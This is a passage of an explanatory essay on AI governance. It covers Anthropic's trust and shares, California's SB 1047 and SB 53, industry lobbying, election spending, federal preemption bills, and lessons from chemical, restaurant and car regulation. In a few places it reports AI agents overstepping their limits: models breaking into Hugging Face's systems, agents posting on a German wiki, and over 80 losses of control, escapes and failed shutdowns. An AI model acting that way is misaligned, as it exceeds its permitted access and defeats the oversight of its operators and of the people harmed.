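The trust could formally replace a majority of the board, which could then replace Amodei. But in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) notes that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. The remaining directors could therefore split three against three, and under the rules in force in October, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust could have prevented such a tie by filling the seat.

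It is also unclear who can overrule the trustees. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to overrule them together. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz, reported that the trust can block important decisions, but under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. The trust also receives advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model.

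None of these arrangements clearly covers an ordinary release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on one. The outside reviews that the trust can request under Anthropic's safety policy can't block a release either. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

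The trustees' independence depends on their careers as well as their finances. In August 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that he was lenient with the company beforehand, but a trustee who might want a job there has a reason not to annoy its executives. The four trustees in October came from global health, national security, central banking and physics. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body, but not an AI safety body.

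### What Anthropic's shareholders can demand

A prospectus has legal force that a safety policy lacks. Under US securities law, investors can sue a company over a materially false or misleading prospectus without proving intent to deceive. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to list every danger it can think of, since investors can't easily sue over a risk it has disclosed. The 69,800 words that Chakravorti counted help protect the company from shareholder lawsuits, but they don't oblige it to reduce any of the risks.

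Anthropic's prospectus gives a more optimistic view of the cost of safety, describing a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is understating both the danger and its willingness to bear that cost. He reads the prospectus as telling investors that the company would slow down only with the rest of the industry, but five weeks after filing it, Anthropic delayed its next model on its own.

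Shareholders who disliked the delay could do little about it. The prospectus warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. They can submit proposals, but the founders can vote them down. If a majority of the founders can't agree, their votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's, which gives outside shareholders some influence. Shareholders can also sell, and a falling share price would make it harder for the company to raise money and keep employees who are paid in stock.

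Investors who want more caution are just as powerless. A pension fund worried about catastrophic risk could not force Anthropic to restore its promise to pause, no matter how many Class A shares it bought.

### Do investors always win?

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares three companies that promise to benefit humanity under different legal forms. Google's parent is an ordinary corporation, OpenAI has moved from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust. Lévesque concludes that all three favour money when it conflicts with their promise, because training AI is so expensive that they have to keep raising funds. Her argument is close to the claim that only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier.

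A good deal of evidence supports her view. Altman's return in 2023 and the end of OpenAI's profit cap both suited investors. Anthropic's board, including directors the trust had chosen, unanimously approved withdrawing the pause promise in February 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's summer index, the three companies received a C+, a C and a C, a small spread for companies with such different structures.

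Anthropic's refusal to give in to the Pentagon, which put billions of dollars of revenue at risk, is hard to fit into this account, and so is the delay in November. But the founders made those decisions, and nobody has shown that the trust or the company's legal form was the reason. Founder control doesn't reliably produce caution either. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, which received a D+ in the same index, and Elon Musk controls xAI, which received an F. Shares with extra votes let founders overrule other shareholders, so how cautious the company is depends on what the founders want.

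Anthropic's founders have a personal financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg reports that each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, which would be worth around $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but that would still leave each with about $4 billion.

Cash reserves may protect a careful company as much as its legal form does. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, so it could afford a six-week delay without raising more. OpenAI lost over $10 billion in a single quarter and has to keep investors willing to fund it. That makes Lévesque's argument more convincing for OpenAI than for Anthropic, at least until Anthropic has to pay for the roughly $800 billion of computing power it has promised to buy.

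OpenAI's public offering will put more pressure on its structure, because new investors could ask for weaker nonprofit control as a condition of investing. Not For Private Gain calls for the company to confirm that the nonprofit's powers and the safety committee's contract will remain in force after the offering. If the nonprofit's board agreed to give up its right to appoint directors, California would get 21 days' notice, during which it could go to court.

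## Advocacy groups and company lobbying over AI laws

California's attorney general could bargain over OpenAI's restructuring because the law already gave him power over charities. A new safety law must first pass a legislature, and the companies it would bind help decide its contents. In California, their lobbying helped remove the duties most likely to delay a release, while small advocacy groups sustained the effort to regulate after a veto.

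### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills on frontier AI. The legislature passed the first, SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Newsom signed the second, SB 53, in September 2025.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, publish a redacted copy and follow it | Much the same |
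| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm | No rule |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down completely | No rule |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No rule |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million |

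The rule against releasing a dangerous model would have mattered most, because it would have let courts judge a release by a standard the developer had not written. The fines were also far larger. A first fine for a model trained with $1 billion of computing power could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 while the legislature was considering it, and Wiener accepted several. He dropped a planned state oversight body, partly on Anthropic's input, according to Ding's *Anthropic thinks benefits of California's AI bill may outweigh costs*. He also removed most of the attorney general's power to sue a careless developer before a disaster happened. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that Anthropic then told Newsom the bill's benefits probably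 outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. OpenAI and other large companies still opposed the bill, arguing that it would chill the AI economy, according to The Next Web.

In his veto message, quoted by KQED, Newsom objected that a bill covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". SB 53 is open to the same objection, since it also covers only models trained with enormous computing power, and its revenue threshold exempts some of their developers from most of its duties. The duties dropped from the vetoed bill better explain why he signed SB 53. Lobbying does not fully explain why they were dropped, because Newsom had also asked academics and industry experts for advice, and SB 53 follows their emphasis on disclosure.

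Legislators kept weakening SB 53 until shortly before they passed it. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed an audit requirement that would have started in 2030. KQED reports that the bill became law only after legislators softened it to overcome industry pushback. It is less clear which company asked for which change.

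The advocacy group Encode co-sponsored both bills. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that usually helps draft a bill and find votes for it. Encode and its allies could not preserve the stronger duties. They did help bring back a frontier AI bill within months of the veto, though Wiener might have tried again without them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic told California

In August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as complying with state AI rules if the developer had signed the European Union's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter did not name SB 53. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had already agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models, so it would have complied with the state's rules without doing anything new.

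Lehane's argument was reasonable, because duplicate rules waste effort and a federal agency, unlike a state, can use classified information in its tests. But a company could have signed the code and then broken it, and California would have had no way to check. The federal testing was also voluntary, so OpenAI could have ended it at any time. The final law includes only a narrow version of Lehane's idea, letting the state accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule.

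Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, days before the final vote. Anthropic (2025) said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It was the first large AI company to back the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic backs California AI safety bill after Newsom vetoed 1st attempt*. Anthropic had little to lose by endorsing the bill, because it already published a safety framework, and the law would stop rivals from saving money by not having one. The endorsement may still have helped the bill, since legislators could no longer assume that every frontier developer opposed it.

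### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

While SB 53 was before the legislature, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. OpenAI demanded, among other things, his private messages about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits in 2025, including the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. Calvin made his subpoena public that October, after Newsom had signed the bill.

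OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its defence against Elon Musk, who was suing over its restructuring. Several of the groups had opposed the restructuring too, and Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk.

Those were fair questions for a company being sued by a rival. Musk had given money to the Future of Life Institute years earlier, though Encode said it had received none from him. But the questions don't explain well why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great". The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, but answering one takes money and lawyers' time that a small nonprofit can hardly spare.

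### Why OpenAI asked for a stronger law

OpenAI supported California's SB 53 only after Governor Newsom had signed it. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has since backed the New York and Illinois laws, which have stronger requirements. On August 21, 2026, a month after admitting its part in the Hugging Face break-in, the company asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing. OpenAI's Chris Lehane also said he wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development.

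One explanation is that OpenAI learned from the accident. Its own models had attacked another company before their release, a stage that SB 53 barely covered. Calvin welcomed the request because, he wrote, the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, and it helps for them to hear it from OpenAI. But he found the company's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny".

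The other explanation for OpenAI's request is that stricter rules would hold back its competitors. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, argues that monitoring, extra staff and review committees would cost newer developers more than they cost OpenAI. He calls this a regulatory "moat", but thinks the safeguards may also be necessary.

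By August OpenAI had already committed itself to wider monitoring, so a legal duty to do it would have added little to its costs. It would have added more to the costs of any rival that monitored less, including large ones such as xAI. This would be equally useful to a company trying to slow its rivals down and to one that wanted to be careful without falling behind, so we can't tell from the request alone which OpenAI is. We would learn more if OpenAI supported a rule that hurt it more than its competitors. A duty to publish every past loss of control might be one, since California alleges that OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80.

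The wording of the request gives some reason for caution. OpenAI wanted the monitoring duty to cover conduct that could get past another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This closely describes the Hugging Face break-in, but probably not the German wiki incident, which became public two weeks later, because OpenAI's agents mainly used the wiki to post messages.

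### Do large companies want rules that hurt small ones?

Kimura's worry is a version of the argument about regulatory capture, which happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Vice President JD Vance made the argument at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, saying that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, we should ask whether they are for the public's benefit or the incumbent's. Harrison (2025), an investor in start-ups, agrees in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, where he describes talk of AI safety as a shield for the largest companies.

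The state laws give little support to the argument that AI regulation protects large companies from smaller competitors. Because California and New York set a $500 million revenue threshold, a start-up with $50 million in revenue has almost nothing to comply with, even if it trains a frontier model. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company just over the threshold and about 0.025% for OpenAI. The laws could therefore burden a few mid-sized developers, but they can't stop exempt companies from competing with OpenAI.

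Because the threshold is based on revenue, a new company with billions from investors but no product to sell could train a very dangerous model and escape most of these duties. A threshold based on spending would cover that company, but it would also bind companies with less income to pay for compliance.

Most large companies fought SB 1047, although it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. This is also hard to reconcile with the argument that safety laws protect them from small rivals. There is better evidence that large companies try to keep rules weak or replace strong ones with weaker ones. The proposal in OpenAI's 2025 letter would have done this in California, and a national law could do it across the country.

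### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and their investors can also try to change who writes the laws. In the United States they often do this through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), which is about as much as OpenAI takes in every 17 hours.

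Two networks, on opposite sides, spent the money:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

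*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. The condition keeps Anthropic's own money out of campaigns, but it may have less effect in practice, because a group with funding for its other work can ask its remaining donors to pay for campaigning.

Bores, a New York state assembly member and co-author of the state's RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, slightly less than Stan's figures imply. Leading the Future helped to defeat a co-author of a safety law, but did not clearly gain a friendlier member of Congress. Other legislators may still have noticed that writing such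 a law can attract $8 million of hostile spending.

That threat looked weaker by the end of the year. After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested seats in the general election. The most Leading the Future spent on one of those seats was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

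Most of the rest went to candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains why the cryptocurrency industry does the same. Its super PACs back candidates who would win anyway, which rewards loyal politicians and makes the PACs look unbeatable. A lot of the industry's influence in Congress comes from looking unbeatable.

The midterm results are limited evidence of how voters view AI safety. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centres with shaping key races, but those voters were often worried about electricity bills and water. Democrats also won control of both chambers, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost in the closest races, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Party therefore probably mattered more than a candidate's position on frontier models.

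### The attempt to override state laws

Leading the Future's main goal is preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter. Companies would have one set of rules to follow, and Congress could decide national security questions instead of the states. But if the federal rules were weak, developers would face less regulation than before.

Congress has so far resisted overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* credits the vote to worker and consumer advocates, who argued that the ban would take away tools the states were already using. Republicans tried again that November, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt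 state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). When that failed too, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override many of these laws.

In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would create federal safety duties in exchange for a three-year preemption of state laws on developing AI models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026). Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption (*Congress Should Do Something*,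 2026).

In July the draft became the main bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It goes further than SB 53 in several ways:

- The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so developers could no longer decide for themselves how little to promise.
- Developers would need an outside audit every year, from an auditor with no financial interest in them.
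- Organisations licensed by the department would assess the very largest developers. They would ask whether the expected benefits of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk.
- Losing control of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody got hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face would almost certainly have qualified.

The bill also uses a spending test. It covers a developer that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. This would include many of the well-funded start-ups that California's law does not cover. The licensed assessments would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

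### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but it was weaker in most other respects.

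Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would certify themselves and the developer could pay them. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. No other agency or official could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress.

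Anthropic had a legitimate reason to want a court involved, because the government had forced it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June on doubtful legal grounds. Anthropic's draft would have prevented that. But a law can let a court check an official's evidence without making it so difficult to stop a dangerous model. Hashim concedes that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its security rules and its treatment of automated AI research, but still reads it as the work of a company protecting itself.

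Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He described the draft as an attempt to put existing proposals into legislative language, and said it left out some things Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) was not reassured, and argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill shows lawmakers what it would accept, and that they may start bargaining from there.

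Anthropic may also have affected a Senate bill. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing what sources called the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Newsquawk relayed a report from the news site Punchbowl that the three had been close to proposing the bill when disagreements with Anthropic put their agreement on hold. The report relies on unnamed sources, and it is unclear whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill.

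As of early December, Congress had passed none of these bills, and any still pending when the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Such a law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

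## What chemical plants, restaurants and car makers show

The AI safety laws of 2025 and 2026 are too new for anyone to have measured whether they reduce harm, but older industries have longer records. Chemical makers tried to regulate themselves, Los Angeles made restaurants show their hygiene grades to customers, and the federal government set safety standards for cars. In each case, researchers have compared companies that faced the pressure with companies that did not.

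### Chemical companies regulate themselves

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans held it against the whole industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The companies also expected stricter regulation. Their trade association responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to join.

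The Responsible Care programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress. The programme's code on pollution was so loose that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. The association could expel members who ignored the programme, but it never did. The programme therefore had much in common with AI companies' promises to governments.

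In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme had worked. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. Companies that had not joined the programme served as the comparison group.

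Members did not clean up any faster than non-members. Some of King and Lenox's calculations showed members improving more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for fixed differences between companies. Companies that joined also tended to pollute more than similar companies that stayed out, and may have joined because membership made them look the same as cleaner firms.

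After 1990, companies outside Responsible Care improved faster than before, while members improved at about the same pace as before. One possible reason is that campaigners and officials turned their attention to the non-members. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period, so the programme would have looked like a success without the comparison group.

The programme may have done more to prevent accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. A larger effect on accidents than on emissions is roughly what one would expect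 if companies were following their own interests, because an accident can wreck a company's own plant, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on its neighbours.

Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members also received fewer planned government inspections than other companies, and possibly more lenient ones. If officials look less closely at a company because it has made a promise, a weak promise can leave the public worse off than no promise.

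### What outside auditors added

In 2002 the association announced that members would need certification from independent auditors. It launched the system in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their audits. Companies had been grading themselves, so this was the obvious remedy. The AI companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to something similar.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either, in a sample of 1,136 plants.

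*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, suggests why. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals but did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company could pass with modest goals. Government rules also covered 75% of the programme's original activities in 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so non-members already had to do much of what the auditors were checking.

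Audits of this kind sometimes work. The same draft cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which found that certified plants cut their pollution more than others did. The results for Responsible Care are still a reason to doubt that hiring an auditor is enough.

King and Lenox contrast the chemical programme with the nuclear industry's inspection body, which a government regulator backed. Twice, that body gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on either pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. The standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning would have impartial checks, but so far no regulator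 backs it.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without showing customers the results. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. A month later, the county's supervisors voted unanimously for a disclosure rule, which took effect in January 1998. After each inspection, a restaurant received a card with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80–89, a C for 70–79, or the score itself if it was below 70. Most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display the card.

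In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie examined inspections and tax records from 1996 to 1998 and found that mandatory hygiene grade cards raised the average inspection score by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. The cards gave restaurants a financial reason to improve. Before them, a change in hygiene had no effect on a restaurant's revenue. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. For a restaurant with average sales of $260,000 a year, an A was worth nearly $15,000.

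The improvement seems to have continued. The share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% when the programme began to 83% in 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. But higher scores don't necessarily mean cleaner kitchens. Inspectors might score more generously when a bad grade can ruin a business, and a change in the scoring rules in July 1997 had alone raised the average score by about eight points.

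Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions, which inspectors could not influence. Admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. The study became a standard example of disclosure that works. Nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited the hospital result in most of the debates about adopting them.

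Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found another explanation for the fall in salmonella cases. In the mid-1990s, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by a single egg ranch. Egg producers tightened their safety practices, and cases fell across the region just as Los Angeles introduced its restaurant grade cards. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

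Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the other counties of Southern California as if they had introduced grades in 1998, though none had. They found much the same "effect" there. When they compared Los Angeles with those counties, which had been through the same outbreak, the benefit disappeared.

Jin and Leslie replied in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They stood by their original finding that admissions fell relative to the rest of California, but conceded that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. Grades in Los Angeles could also have improved hygiene in nearby counties, for example if chains cleaned all their kitchens, and comparing the counties would then hide a real benefit. Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them.

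The re-analysis did not examine inspection scores or revenue, so there is still evidence that restaurants responded to the cards. It is not known whether fewer people fell ill as a result. There is even less reason to expect a benefit from AI transparency laws, because they produce long documents that few customers read, while a restaurant's grade is a single letter that customers see as they decide where to eat.

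### Federal standards for cars

American car makers long treated road deaths as mainly other people's responsibility. *Towards guardrails, not guidelines*, a policy essay from the AI company Imbue, describes how they advertised better brakes and steel bodies while insisting that governments should do more through better roads, licensing and traffic management.

In November 1965 Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused car makers of ignoring known dangers in their cars' design. A Senate subcommittee was already holding hearings on car safety. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise to him in front of the senators. The scandal brought far more attention to the book and the hearings. Congress unanimously passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that year.

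The act let a federal agency set minimum safety standards for every new car. The first standards took effect in January 1968 and required features such as seat belts and steering columns that absorb some of the force when a driver hits them. Manufacturers had to pay for these features, but no company could undercut the others by leaving them out. It took Nader and the press to get the law passed, but the standards stayed in force after public attention moved on.

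In 1966 about 5.5 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. The rate was about 2.5 in 1986 and 1.3 in 2023. The act was not responsible for all of the decline, because the rate had already been falling for decades. It fell by about 41% in the twenty years before the act and by about 54% in the twenty years after it. Better roads, lower speed limits and campaigns against drink-driving also helped in the later period.

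The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the standards had saved no lives overall. He used trends from before the act to predict how many people would have died without it, and found that the actual number was about the same. He explained this by saying that drivers who feel safer take more risks. Suppose new equipment makes each crash 20% less likely to kill the people in the car. If drivers then have 25% more crashes, just as many people in cars die as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and pedestrians are worse off.

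Other researchers disputed Peltzman's result. Leon Robertson objected that Peltzman had not properly separated regulated cars from vehicles the standards did not cover, such as motorcycles. Robertson later compared cars built before and after the standards and estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. In 1984 Robert Crandall and John Graham found some evidence of riskier driving, but not enough to cancel the benefit. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied state seat belt laws and found no significant evidence that belts made drivers more reckless, although the belts saved fewer lives than the government had claimed.

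Most of this evidence suggests that the standards saved lives, but Peltzman's question is still worth asking of any safety rule. An AI company that trusts its new monitoring might train or release a more dangerous model than it would have risked before. Equipment standards can also depend on people using the equipment. Only about one driver in seven wore a seat belt in the early 1980s, before states began to require it.

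### Volvo and the case for rewarding safety

In 1956 Ford promoted safety features including seat belts, which cost $9 extra. The campaign did little for sales, and Henry Ford II reportedly complained that his executive Robert McNamara "is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars". Three years later Volvo made the three-point belt standard and let competitors use the design. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) credits this decision with helping to make Volvo one of the best-known car brands in the world. According to Volvo, seat belts have saved more than a million lives.

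Volvo introduced its seat belt nine years before federal law required belts in new cars, so a company can put safety first without a mandate and do well. But one success and one failure don't show how often this works, and the belt was unusually easy to sell because it protects the person who buys the car. The buyer of an AI model gains little from safeguards that protect strangers from a cyberattack. Volvo's example also did not make belts universal in the United States.

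Arbel, a law professor, wants governments to reward AI developers for safety, partly because he sees little political appetite in the United States for mandates. He proposes four kinds of reward:

- tax credits for research on AI safety, modelled on a 1983 law that encouraged drug companies to work on rare diseases
- tax credits for customers who use AI systems with a safety certificate, and preference for safe developers in government purchasing
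- licences that let a company earn modest royalties when competitors use its safety inventions
- prizes, such as a presidential medal for breakthroughs in safety research.

The customers' credit could be worth far more than the fines in AI safety laws. Arbel suggests a credit of 10% as an example. If American customers spent $20 billion a year with a developer, certification would save them up to $2 billion a year. The developer would then have a strong reason to get certified, and also to lobby for an easy test.

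Arbel accepts that it is hard to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, since scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability. In his words, "We do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI." He would therefore use the rewards partly to find out what works, and start with common-sense requirements that officials revise once or twice a year. This is reasonable for research grants but riskier for a certificate, because customers may trust it before anyone knows whether the requirements behind it improve safety.

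Arbel also cites a US workplace safety scheme whose members have injury rates about half their industries' average. That figure has the same problem as the early evidence on chemical plants, since workplaces that were already safe may be more likely to join. He believes that rewards don't rule out other policies and would make later mandates easier. The lighter inspections that Responsible Care members received suggest that officials may relax once a company has earned a badge, a danger he does not discuss.

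### Where the comparison with AI fails

Harm in these industries was frequent enough to count. About 50,000 people died on American roads in 1966, so an effective safety standard might show up in the figures within a few years, but economists still argued over the standards' effect for decades. Food poisoning was harder to measure. When Ho and colleagues planned a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, they found that hospital cases there were too few and varied too much to reliably show even a 20% improvement.

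No AI catastrophe has happened yet, and if a law prevented one, we might not be able to tell. Suppose the risk is 1% a year and a law halves it. The chance of getting through twenty years without a catastrophe would rise from about 82% to about 90%. Twenty years without one would be likely either way, so it would be very weak evidence that the law had worked.

The products also changed slowly. The seat belt design from 1959 still works in new cars, and the chemical association could take five years to bring in its audits without the factories changing too much in the meantime. But some of OpenAI's tests for hacking ability needed rebuilding within months. For AI, a duty to keep records or allow inspections would therefore stay useful for longer than a detailed technical standard.

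Restaurant inspectors had a list of what to check, and took off five points for food at the wrong temperature, three for evidence of cockroaches and two for a dirty toilet. No such list existed for judging the long-range autonomy of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

There were also thousands of restaurants and chemical plants for researchers to compare, while the frontier has only a handful of companies.

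These differences make some of the older findings more worrying for AI. Self-regulation did not make emissions fall faster in an industry where every large plant had to report its pollution to the government, so it is unlikely to do better in AI, where outsiders can see less.

Governments could also copy the federal law that made each chemical plant report its emissions. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because of that law, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers have no catastrophes to report, but they do have escapes, unauthorised intrusions and failed shutdowns. If a public record of these incidents named each company, which California's will not do, researchers could see whether there were fewer of them after a new rule or audit.
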